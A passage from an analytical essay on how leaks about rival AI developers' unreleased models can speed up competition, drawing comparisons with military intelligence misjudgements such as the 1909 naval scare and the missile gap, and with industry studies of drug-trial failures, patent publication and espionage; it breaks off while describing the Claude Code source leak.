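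This is serious evidence of concern inside the companies, but it doesn't show how common that concern is. Anthropic and OpenAI employ thousands of people, and those who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. Mills also wrote that the internal models had not yet surpassed humans in virtually every field, which readers could easily miss in a story about models too powerful to release. Competitors learned even less from the article, which has no benchmark scores for the hidden models and doesn't indicate which of the two companies was ahead.

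Both companies replied with statements about caution. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if that put it at a disadvantage. Neither reply contradicted the claim that the companies had far stronger models than they had released, so readers had little reason to lower their expectations.

### How expectations feed back into the race

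A leak can speed up a race even if rival engineers learn nothing from it, because it may change what investors will pay for a developer's shares. Suppose a developer raises $10 billion at a valuation of $200 billion, including the new money. It sells 5% of the company. If a leak persuades investors that it is worth $400 billion, it can raise the same amount by selling 2.5%, or still sell 5% and buy twice as many chips. Its competitors then need to impress the same investors. Altman's decision to spend his time on capital and data centres shows how much OpenAI's plans depended on outside money.

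The effects of a leak can compound as companies respond to each other's spending. If a leak leads one company to spend an extra $1 billion, and each company then responds to the other's latest increase with one half as large, the increases are $1 billion, $500 million, $250 million and so on, for a total of $2 billion. If each increase is 80% of the one before, the total is $5 billion. Nobody has measured this percentage for AI developers. It probably depends on how easily they can borrow and whether chips are available to buy.

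Customers can add to the pressure before a model is on sale. A bank that reads about Mythos might delay a long contract with OpenAI until it has tried Mythos as well, which would give OpenAI a reason to promise something better soon. The bank might also delay buying Anthropic's existing models, so a leak can hurt the company whose progress it reveals. Companies will pay more for defence if they fear that hackers will soon have stronger tools, and this gives every developer a reason to offer a cybersecurity model.

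News of a strong competitor can settle arguments about priorities inside a company. OpenAI employees had already complained that Sora was taking computing power from the contest with Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI closed it. Expectations of danger lead other employees to favor slowing down, as the debates Mills describes show. If enough researchers refused to work on the next model, a developer might have to slow down even if investors wanted it to speed up.

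Governments have slowed releases more directly. Anthropic had privately warned American officials about Mythos at least a month before 10 April, according to Axios reporting that Nolan cites. That was more than two weeks before the Fortune story, so the leak wasn't what alerted them. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported that by early May the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access and was considering executive actions on future releases.

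Soon afterward, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. The Information reported that Altman told staff officials would approve access "customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The article connects the request to the administration's recent confrontation with Anthropic, so concern about Anthropic's models seems to have delayed a competitor's product.

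Such a delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally or training the next one. If governments hold back releases while internal work continues, the internal-deployment gap grows, and outsiders have to rely more on leaks to learn how far developers have got.

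## Leaks and misjudged rivals in military history

Governments relied on fragments of information about their rivals long before AI companies did. Many government archives are now open, so historians can compare what a government believed about a rival with what the rival really had.

Few of the best-known cases are strictly accidental leaks. Germany's early battleship orders became known through a newspaper and British informants, the Soviet Union deliberately displayed its new bombers, and Allied soldiers seized Germany's nuclear papers. But in each case one side had to judge a hidden programme from a small part of it, as an AI developer does after a rival's leak.

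### The British naval scare of 1909

In 1908 Britain aimed to keep more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined. The ships that mattered were dreadnoughts, a faster and more heavily armed type that Britain had introduced in 1906. Germany published its construction timetable in law, so British planners could work out years ahead how many dreadnoughts Germany would have.

On 13 October 1908 the newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that Germany had already assigned orders for two battleships that it was not due to order until April 1909. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces how the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, checked the story. Its attaché in Berlin confirmed the report. Trevor Dawson, an executive at the arms maker Vickers, went to look at the Schichau shipyard in Danzig. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the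 ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship.

H. H. Mulliner, who managed another arms company, had been warning since 1906 that the German gun maker Krupp was expanding. But his firm stood to profit from British naval spending, so the Admiralty wanted confirmation from a source with no financial stake.

They were less careful about what the early orders meant. According to The Spectator (1909), Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, said that Germany had ordered four ships of its 1909 programme the previous autumn. Edmond Slade, the head of naval intelligence, saw no reason why Germany could not finish the ships in little more than two years. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. It now expected Germany to have 17 and thought 21 possible.

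At the end of March 1909 the German navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, admitted that he had promised two of the contracts early. He said he did this to get a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after 1 April. Neither ship entered service early. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, so the forecast of 17 was 70% too high, and even the forecast from before the scare was 30% too high.

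Seligmann thinks the Admiralty probably went wrong because it had seen only the impressive side of German industry. British attachés had toured excellent shipyards and gun factories. The Admiralty's surviving papers contain little sign that it knew the German navy made hasty design changes during construction, or that a monopoly supplier usually delivered armour plate late. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship.

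Tirpitz's explanation reassured nobody in London. He had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and after the British discovered that this was false, they also ignored a denial that was true. Britain's senior admiral, John Fisher, wrote that the country needed "a large margin against lying".

Newspapers and opposition politicians campaigned for eight new dreadnoughts under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Cabinet opponents of the expansion, led by David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, offered four. The government compromised by ordering four and promising four more if Britain needed them. On 26 July McKenna confirmed the extra four, according to Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates. By then he was also citing new battleships in Italy and Austria.

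Even the opponents accepted four ships, so the news of early German orders can explain at most the other four. Britain's navy budget rose by £2.8 million in 1909 and £5.5 million in 1910, as a critic complained in a later debate recorded in Hansard. It would probably have risen somewhat even without the scare, because a 1908 German law had already increased planned construction from three large ships a year to four.

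### Flyorov's letter to Stalin

Georgy Flyorov was a 29-year-old physicist serving in the Soviet forces when he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, rightly, that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet one, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

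American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold papers on fission so that Germany could not use them. This hid their results, but a specialist could see that something was missing. Flyorov could treat their silence as an index because they had not intended to convey any information by it.

Georgy Flerov also had a clue from his own work. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and no American had responded. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's director, recalled that this complete silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to Ptak, a dealer in science books who quotes him.

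Flyorov's inference was less secure than it looks in hindsight. The war had taken physicists away from their usual work in many countries, and the Soviet Union had suspended its own nuclear research in 1941 for that reason. The lack of published papers could have meant American physicists were busy with radar.

It is also unclear whether the letter changed Soviet policy. Carnegie Corporation (1995), in an account of Holloway's research, reports that in September 1941 a Soviet spy in London confirmed Britain's decision to build a bomb. Stalin's government therefore had more direct evidence seven months before Flyorov wrote. It restarted uranium research in September 1942. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. This order of events suggests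 that officials already trusted the spies' reports when they found a use for Flyorov.

Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet bomb project only after August 1945, when the destruction of Hiroshima proved to everyone that a bomb would work. The United States had released this news deliberately. The Soviets also benefited from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, who gave them a sketch of the American bomb and its main dimensions.

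Meanwhile, the Americans were underestimating the Soviets. After the war, American and British intelligence tracked the German scientists whom the Soviet Union was recruiting. According to the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, the early results of this tracking encouraged the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up the fallout within days.

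### The Alsos mission and Joseph Rotblat

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, grew out of a fear that Germany would build one first. The Allies knew that German physicists had discovered fission, but they knew little about Germany's progress toward a bomb. In late 1943 the United States set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies to find out.

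In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the abandoned papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. He concluded from them that Germany was not close to completing a bomb and had not even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The team found the last German experimental reactor at Haigerloch in April 1945 and took it apart.

The Allies got further confirmation from Farm Hall, an English country house where they held ten German scientists from July 1945 and secretly recorded them. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, several at first refused to believe it. Their astonishment was better evidence than an official statement would have been, because they were not speaking for an Allied audience.

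The good news from Strasbourg did not slow the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944 the United States had spent a large part of the project's eventual cost of about $2 billion and was still at war with Japan. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered. They tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after the surrender.

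Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team, left the Manhattan Project. In an account published 40 years later, he wrote that he had joined only because Germany might get the bomb. Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the team, told him that the Germans had given up, and Rotblat asked to go home. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. By his account, colleagues who shared some of his doubts stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers.

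Rotblat also had to promise not to tell colleagues his real reason for leaving. Because the Alsos findings were secret, many people at Los Alamos could not have acted on them even if they had felt as he did. A government that publishes alarming estimates of a rival but keeps reassuring ones secret will cause more racing than the full evidence justifies.

### The bomber and missile gaps

The bomber gap began with a deliberate display, not an accidental leak. In July 1955 the Soviet Union flew its new long-range bomber, the M-4, past foreign observers at an air show in Moscow. By the usual account, ten aircraft passed overhead, turned out of sight and came round again with eight others, so observers counted 28 instead of 18.

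American analysts combined the count with guesses about factory space, and some forecast that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960. It had fewer than 200, and built no more than about 125 M-4s in total. The M-4 fell well short of its intended range, so the Soviet Union had little reason to build hundreds.

Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget in 1956, and the American bomber fleet eventually peaked at more than 2,500 aircraft. The supposed gap explains only part of that growth, because American factories were already building many bombers before the air show. In July 1956, the first U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union photographed nine bomber bases and found no M-4s. President Eisenhower could not use the photographs to calm the public without revealing the flights.

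The missile gap followed in 1957, when the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. Its rocket proved that the Soviets could build an intercontinental missile, but not that they had built many. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He could have said this whether or not it was true, but Sputnik made Americans more likely to believe him.

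In 1958 an American intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. By June 1961 the central estimate for that year had fallen to between 50 and 100 launchers. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, put the figure at 120 or more, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, thought there were only a few.

American satellites settled the argument. After repeated failures, the secret Corona programme recovered its first film from orbit in August 1960, and that one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 analysts had enough coverage to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now generally put the real number at four, so the 1958 forecast was more than 100 times too high.

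John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. As president he sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes early in 1961, before the September estimate, and did not reverse the build-up afterwards. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. Some Air Force commanders had asked for several thousand Minutemen, so the photographs may have helped keep the number down.

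In October 1961 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, so Khrushchev could no longer bluff. Some historians think this was one reason he sent missiles to Cuba the following year, as a quick way to narrow the gap. If they are right, exposing a rival's weakness can lead it to take a greater risk rather than back down.

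### The MiG-25

Western analysts learned about the MiG-25 from deliberate Soviet displays and from evidence the Soviets could not hide. The Soviet Union claimed world speed records with it from 1965 and showed it publicly at an air display near Moscow in July 1967. In 1971 Israeli radar tracked one at about 3.2 times the speed of sound.

The MiG-25 really was fast, but analysts wrongly inferred its other capabilities from its speed. They saw huge engines and large wings, and since large wings help a light aircraft turn tightly, many concluded that it was an agile long-range fighter that nothing in the West could match.

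The US Air Force was already planning the fighter that became the F-15, having begun studies in 1965, but the MiG-25 helped the Air Force win support for an expensive, very high-performance design. The Air Force chose McDonnell Douglas's proposal in 1969, and the F-15 entered service in January 1976. The United States also began developing a long-range missile, the Seekbat, to shoot down the MiG-25, but never put it into service.

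On 6 September 1976 Lieutenant Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 from a base near Vladivostok to Hakodate in Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. American and Japanese specialists took the aircraft apart before returning it. It was made mostly of heavy nickel steel rather than titanium, so it needed large wings to lift the weight. Its radar was powerful but used old-fashioned vacuum tubes. Belenko told his interviewers that pilots had orders not to exceed 2.8 times the speed of sound, because higher speeds could destroy the engines. The aircraft was an interceptor, built to climb fast and shoot at bombers. It turned badly and had a short range.

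A defector's aircraft resembles leaked model weights more than a leaked announcement, since outsiders could examine the aircraft itself. The evidence came eight months after the F-15 entered service, too late to affect its design. The United States had built the F-15 to beat an aircraft that did not exist, but the mistake did not turn out badly, and the fighter went on to win more than 100 air battles without a loss.

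### Why the estimates were usually too high

| Subject | What the rival believed or feared | What proved true | Time until the truth was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| German dreadnoughts in spring 1912 | 17, perhaps 21 | 10 | 3 years |
| American nuclear research in 1942 | A secret project | A secret project | 3 years |
| The German bomb | Possibly ahead of the Allies | No working reactor | 5 years |
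| Soviet heavy bombers in 1960 | Up to 800 | Fewer than 200 | 5 years |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 | Up to 500 | 4 | 4 years |
| The MiG-25 | An agile long-range fighter | A fast but clumsy interceptor | 9 years |

Only Flyorov, who drew the most modest conclusion, was right. He inferred that a project existed but did not estimate its size or when it would succeed. The others turned a true observation into a forecast by assuming that a rival would do everything it appeared able to do. The Admiralty assumed that Germany would build fast ships because it had fine shipyards, and American analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would mass-produce its rocket once it had one that worked.

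A rival's bottlenecks are harder to see than its achievements. Late armour plate, a bomber's short range and engines that burned out each held back a programme, but an air show or speed record would not have revealed any of these problems.

Planners may also have acted on high estimates that they only half believed. Suppose four unnecessary battleships would cost Britain £8 million, and being four ships short in a war would cost it £400 million. Building them is worthwhile if the chance of needing them is above 2%, so a minister who thinks the alarming report is 90% likely to be wrong should still build. The 1909 forecast was badly wrong, but the spending could have been reasonable. In practice, people who want to spend the money have a reason to present the worst case as likely, and the public may never learn that the report was thought to be probably wrong.

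Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often such errors happen, because expensive false alarms are named and studied more than other estimates. Suppose that of 100 estimates of a rival's strength, 20 are far too high, 20 are far too low and 60 are about right. If historians write about half of the high ones and a tenth of the rest, they will discuss ten overestimates and eight others. A reader who generalized from those 18 cases would conclude that 56% of estimates are far too high, when the true share is 20%.

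People also remember disastrous underestimates, such as the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, so the bias may be weaker than in this example. The cases also aren't independent, because the same American agencies, under the same political pressures, produced the estimates behind both the bomber gap and the missile gap. The cases show that competent organisations with several sources can be wrong by a wide margin for years, but they can't show how often this happens.

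### Whether good news slowed anyone down

In the racing models, a leader that learns its rival is far behind can slow down and take more care. The United States learned this about Germany in 1944 and about the Soviet Union in 1961, but it slowed down very little either time.

One explanation is that the programmes had acquired new purposes. Scientists had started work on the bomb because of Germany, but it became a weapon against Japan and then a source of influence over the Soviet Union. Contractors, officers and members of Congress with factories in their districts also come to depend on large projects. And evidence that a rival is behind tends to arrive late, because a government can't easily prove that a rival lacks something. By the time Goudsmit reached Strasbourg, the Manhattan Project was already building its factories and bombs.

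Britain came closest to a response it could stop if the news was good. The government made four of its eight ships conditional, which gave it four months to find out more before committing to them. In July, the German evidence was no more alarming than it had been in March, but McKenna confirmed the ships anyway and added Italy and Austria to his reasons. A staged response saves money only if decision-makers are willing to cancel the later stage.

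The naval race eventually eased. From 1912 Germany put more of its money into its army and gave battleships lower priority because Russia was expanding its military. Cost also slowed the battleship programme, but reassuring news about Britain played no obvious part.

### Safety under pressure

No surviving record from these cases links a change in safety precautions to a particular piece of news about a rival, but some records show what hurried programmes did.

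In 1942, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and concluded that it would not. The project was less careful about everyday hazards. In September 1944, an explosion at a uranium plant in the Philadelphia Navy Yard killed two workers. At Los Alamos, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin each received a fatal dose of radiation while handling the same plutonium core, Daghlian in August 1945 and Slotin in May 1946. Japan had announced its surrender before either Los Alamos accident, so the pressure of the race can't be the direct cause, but the scientists may have kept risky habits they formed during the war.

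From 1949 the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, discharged highly radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villages downstream used for drinking water. Soviet leaders were in a hurry because the United States already had the bomb. They also had little regard for the people affected, so no one can say how much less harm a slower programme would have done.

The missile gap is the clearest example of fear of a rival leading to a dangerous practice. The US Air Force began keeping some of its bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board so that a surprise missile attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. In January 1966, one collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The Air Force ended the flights after another bomber crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January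 1968.

Both crashes happened years after satellites had disproved the missile gap. By then the Soviet Union had built hundreds of missiles, which gave the Air Force a better reason for the flights than it had at the start. But the flights began during a scare about missiles that mostly didn't exist, and the Air Force did not stop them when the estimate fell in 1961.

### What changes when the rivals are AI companies

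A company has less reason than a navy to plan for the worst. Britain could have starved if it had lost command of the sea, whereas an AI developer that comes second can usually still sell its product. Suppose answering a rival would cost a developer $1 billion, and failing to answer a real threat would cost it $4 billion in lost business. It should then respond only if the threat is at least 25% likely to be real, compared with 2% in the battleship example. Developers who believe the first company to build a superhuman AI will control the future would expect far larger losses and respond to much weaker evidence.

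AI developers can also act before anyone has time to correct a mistake. Britain needed more than two years to build a battleship, and its ministers argued for months before ordering the last four. OpenAI assigned its agents on the day it heard the Navier–Stokes rumour, which also overstated a rival's progress. But mistakes about a rival's AI capabilities can come to light sooner. The West waited nine years to examine a MiG-25, while anyone could compare GPT-5.5 with the claims about Mythos within weeks of the leaked draft. Outsiders can't make such a comparison when a developer keeps its best model internal.

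Much of the argument in 1909 and in the 1950s was about numbers, since one dreadnought or one missile posed little threat. But a developer that has trained one AI model can quickly run thousands of copies, limited mainly by its supply of chips. An AI company is therefore less likely to repeat the mistake of the missile gap, when analysts took one working rocket for a large force.

Leaked benchmark scores are more likely than leaked model weights to make developers misjudge a rival, as analysts misjudged the MiG-25. Like speed records, benchmark scores can be accurate and still show little about how a system performs at anything else. Examining Belenko's aircraft let analysts correct their mistake but didn't give the United States a usable fleet, whereas a rival that obtained a model's weights could use the model the same day.

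Satellites are less help than they were in 1961. Analysts can use satellite photographs of data centres to estimate how much computing power a company has, but the photographs can't show what it has trained there or whether the training worked.

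## Leaks and rival disclosures in industry

Military history offers a few famous cases, but industry has thousands of drug trials and patent applications, so economists can compare firms that received news about a rival with similar firms that did not. None of the large studies covers accidental leaks. In most, companies disclosed the information because the law required it or investors expected it, and in one, spies stole it.

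### When a competitor's drug fails

When a competitor abandons a similar drug, a drug company has one fewer rival, but its own drug may fail for the same reason. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) measured which effect matters more. These disclosures were deliberate and often compulsory. Companies have to register their trials publicly, and they report failures in press releases and financial filings.

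Krieger followed 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each a drug under development for one disease. All had reached phase II, usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Only about 16% of drugs that start phase II win approval, so companies have good reason to look for early signs of failure.

The study compared projects whose competitor had failed in the past two quarters with projects of the same age, for the same disease, that had received no such news. Companies officially stopped an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter. Applying Krieger's estimates to that rate gives roughly these results:

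| Competitor's failed drug | Change in the rate of stopping | Projects stopped within six months, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No recent failure | – | 24 |
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | +109% | 50 |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% | 28 |
| Same disease, different mechanism | −5% (not statistically significant) | 23 |

Companies cared more about whether the technology worked than about having one fewer competitor. Losing a competitor made them more likely to continue only if that competitor used a different mechanism and the market had few other competitors. But even after the most relevant kind of failure, they continued about 95% of their projects. The true share is probably lower, because companies also abandon projects without announcing it.

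Two similar drugs might fail at about the same time without either company reacting to the other. To check for this, Krieger looked only at projects early in phase II, which were unlikely to have their own results yet, and found similar effects. Some companies also said they were reacting to a competitor. After Incyte's cancer drug epacadostat failed in 2018, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and cited that failure.

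The data also allow an indirect test of leaks. If bad results had regularly leaked, rivals should have started abandoning more projects before the official announcement. Krieger found no significant change in abandonment in the three quarters beforehand, though for the most similar drugs the estimate is consistent with anything from a 21% fall to a 38% rise. Leaks may have had a modest effect, but probably nothing close to the doubling that followed an announcement.

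AI leaks usually concern successes. Unlike a failure, a rival's success suggests that a method is feasible but also that competition will be stronger. If AI developers also care more about feasibility than about competition, a leaked success should encourage rivals using similar methods more often than it discourages them. Krieger studied only failures, and noted that successes are harder to study because companies may reveal them over several announcements.

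### A law that published inventions early

Until 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required it to publish most new applications after 18 months. Inventors could opt out only by giving up patent protection abroad. Those who didn't opt out knew in advance when they would be forced to disclose.

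Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 US patents that had European "twins" for the same inventions. Europe already published applications after 18 months, so the law changed the timing only for the US patents. After the change, the US patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, relative to their twins. They also took 25% to 29% less time to collect their first few citations. In the published version, Hegde and colleagues (2023) estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half.

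Citations measure learning imperfectly because patent examiners add some of them. But the European twin was already public, so the result suggests that inventors often miss information available elsewhere. The effect on the time to a first citation was larger for patents with Japanese twins, which most American engineers couldn't read. An AI leak that makes headlines may therefore affect rivals even if specialists could already have found the same facts.

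Rivals used the earlier information to build on related inventions and to avoid repeating the closest ones. Hegde and colleagues found that patents' overlap with later ones rose by about 12% among moderately similar patents and fell by about 2% among the most similar. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* also found that the law reduced duplicated research in both the US and European patent systems.

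Companies that had faced longer patent delays increased their research spending by more after the law. An extra delay of about 16 months was associated with an increase of about 4%. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of twins because the longest delays were in fields such as digital communications, which were also going through the dot-com boom and crash.

*Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation* (Kim, 2019) found that the disclosure law encouraged innovation by giving firms access to other companies' science, but discouraged it by exposing their own business plans. Firms with the most to lose changed the wording of their patents to hide commercially useful clues. An accidental leak exposes only one company, so the 4% average could understate how much a leak would encourage rivals to innovate.

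Patents also gave rivals a reason to develop something different, because a company that used a published invention might later have to pay royalties. Earlier publication also helped companies make deals. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that biomedical companies licensed inventions about ten months sooner after the law took effect. An AI developer that accidentally reveals an unpatented training method can't count on royalties, so rivals have less reason to avoid copying the method.

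### What stolen knowledge was worth

Theft can show how much a laggard gains from knowledge it did not develop, although it is not an accidental leak. Informants for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, collected technical information in the West. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used Stasi records to compare the flow of information about each industry with later changes in the productivity gap between East and West Germany.

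The Stasi collected 189,725 items through espionage over two decades. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without this espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's by the end of the Cold War. An earlier version of their paper (2017) put East German productivity at about 35% of the West German level in 1989. A 13.3% reduction would have lowered that to about 30%, a difference of about five percentage points.

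A few items seem to have provided much of the benefit. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of the items they assessed as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect per item, but items in the low-value group also seemed to help. Information flows had no clear relationship with productivity growth in 18 other Western countries, which makes it less likely that the East German result was a coincidence.

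Industries already close to the West German level gained about 12 times as much from the same flow of information as those furthest behind, whose gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use what the spies sent. A leaked AI method would similarly help a developer with experienced researchers and plenty of chips more than it would help a newcomer.

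East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, so spying seems to have replaced some of their own research. The patent law had the opposite effect, perhaps because companies could learn from published inventions but couldn't freely copy them. Leaked code might, like the stolen information, save a competitor work instead of prompting it to spend more. But an AI company under commercial pressure would probably use the time saved to get further ahead, which an East German state enterprise had less reason to do.

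Accidentally leaked information will often be less useful to a competitor than stolen information, because a competitor can ask spies for what it needs but can't choose what leaks. In November 1986, for example, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered material on it in 1988.

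### The iPhone left in a bar

In March 2010 an Apple engineer left a prototype of the iPhone 4 in a bar in Redwood City, California. A man picked it up and sold it for $5,000 to the website Gizmodo, which took it apart and published the details on 19 April. Apple confirmed that the phone was genuine by asking for it back in writing. Apple announced the iPhone 4 on 7 June and began selling it on 24 June.

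Competitors learned about the phone's sharper screen, larger battery and front-facing camera, but nine weeks was too little time to design a response. HTC's Evo 4G, which also had a front-facing camera, went on sale in early June. HTC had announced it in March, before Gizmodo published the leak, so it was not a reaction to it.

Apple's lawyer told police that the story would hurt sales because customers would wait for the new model. Apple had sold 8.75 million iPhones in the first quarter of 2010. In the second it sold 8.4 million, including about 1.7 million of the new iPhone 4 in the last three days. Sales of older models therefore fell by about 23%, to 6.7 million. The leak may not have caused this drop, because Apple had launched a new iPhone every summer since 2007 and many customers would have waited anyway. Apple itself also announced the new phone almost three weeks before the quarter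 ended.

Investors can react to product rumours before anyone has checked them. In May 2007 the website Engadget reported that Apple had delayed the first iPhone by several months, relying on a fake email that had reached Apple employees. Apple's shares fell by about 4% within minutes, then recovered most of the loss after the company denied the report. Apple could settle the matter with a statement about a date, but an AI company would find it harder to disprove a false claim about what its unreleased model can do.

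Some investors also trade before news becomes public. IESE's *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* (2026) describes a study of 1,916 companies affected by the American patent law. Short-term investors bought shares before the patent applications became public and sold them afterwards, while long-term investors did not adjust their holdings. The effect was strongest when investors could anticipate the disclosure. Fewer investors can prepare for accidental leaks because they have no scheduled date, but people who hear a rumour may still move the share price before a reporter publishes it. A study of the publication day alone could therefore miss part of the reaction.

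### The Osborne effect

Companies fear the Osborne effect, in which news of a better product stops customers from buying the current one. It is named after the Osborne Computer Corporation, which began selling one of the first successful portable computers in 1981. In early 1983 its founder, Adam Osborne, told journalists about planned successors. In the usual story, customers stopped buying the existing model, the company ran out of cash, and it filed for bankruptcy that September. Osborne disclosed the plans deliberately, so even if the story is true, it describes a badly timed announcement, not a leak.

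Osborne had other problems. Kaypro was selling a portable computer with a much larger screen for about the same price, and Compaq had one that could run software written for the IBM PC. Both would have taken customers from Osborne even if its founder had said nothing. A later account blames poor management instead, describing how the company spent about $2 million building more of the old computers to avoid wasting $150,000 worth of leftover circuit boards.

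Nokia's decline in 2011 is a better-documented case, and it did involve a leak. In February, reporters obtained a memo in which the chief executive, Stephen Elop, compared the company to a burning oil platform. Days later, Nokia announced that it would replace its main smartphone system, Symbian, with Microsoft's Windows Phone, but the first Windows phones didn't go on sale until November. Nokia's smartphone sales fell by 31% between the first and second quarters, from 24.2 million to 16.7 million. The leaked memo probably explains little of this decline, because customers learned about the switch from the official announcement, and Apple and makers of Android phones were already taking market share from Nokia.

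These cases make it plausible that customers delay purchases, but they don't show that such delays can ruin an otherwise healthy company. Customers have the most reason to wait when a product is expensive, they expect to keep it for years, and a better one is coming soon. A person who pays $20 a month for an AI model can use it today and switch when a better one appears. The Osborne effect should therefore be weak for monthly AI subscriptions and stronger for long contracts.

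### Which findings apply to AI developers

Krieger's finding that companies react most to news about their own technology probably applies to AI. The leading developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so a leaked method could be relevant to all of them. Their reactions might not last as long as those of drug companies, because an AI developer can often test a leaked idea on a small model within days. A typical drug project spends two and a half years in phase II, during which a competitor's result may be the best evidence a company has. In Krieger's data, companies with drugs already in phase III did not respond to phase II failures, and AI developers with good results of their own may also ignore news from a competitor that is further behind.

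The reduction in duplicate research depends much more on patents. AI developers often sell products that do nearly the same thing, and a leak about a popular feature may lead several of them to copy it. The increase in research spending is more likely to carry over to AI. Hegde and colleagues found that it was strongest in fields where technology changed quickly and companies valued secrecy, both of which are true of AI. This finding is only suggestive because it comes from a small sample of public companies.

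The East German evidence suggests that most leaks would narrow the gap between the leading developers without helping distant competitors catch up. Leaked model weights are an exception, because even a newcomer could run them. If developers cut corners when the race is close, leaks that mainly help the nearest rivals could be more dangerous than leaks that help everyone equally.

None of these studies measured safety investment, and drug companies would be a poor guide to how AI developers invest in safety. A drug company that learns it is behind can't skip its remaining trials, because regulators won't approve a drug without evidence that it is safe and effective. Independent boards can also stop a trial that is harming patients. AI developers mostly decide for themselves how long to test a model, so they are freer to respond to a competitor's progress by testing less.

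## How developers respond to their own leaks

A developer can't make its rivals forget a leak, but its response affects what else they learn and how many people see the material. Most companies combine several of these responses:

| Response | What rivals can infer | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The material is genuine | Rivals stop doubting it |
| Deny | Little, unless the company is usually truthful | Lost credibility if the denial proves false |
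| Remove the material | It is genuine and worth protecting | Legal work and more publicity |
| Announce early | How far the project has got | Less time to test and prepare |
| Restrict access | The model is dangerous, or too expensive to offer widely | Lost sales |
| Tighten secrecy | Very little | Fewer people who could notice a hazard |
| Publish more | Real progress, and perhaps methods | Help for competitors |

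Anthropic revealed little by confirming the Claude Code leak, because it could hardly have denied that half a million lines of working code were its own. Confirming a vague rumour reveals more. A company can avoid this by answering "no comment" to every question about unreleased models, but it then has to leave harmful false rumours uncorrected.

An early announcement lets a developer replace an exaggerated rumour with test results, but it can also cut testing short. If a company planned eight more weeks of tests and launches six weeks early, it has only two weeks for them. It can avoid this by announcing the model and delaying the release, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

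### What the Claude Code leak revealed

On 31 March 2026, Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, noticed that an update to Claude Code included a source map, a debugging file that links the scrambled code users receive to the readable original. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage.

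The code contained dozens of feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off, for functions that Anthropic had not released. *Inside Claude Code* describes several of the hidden functions:

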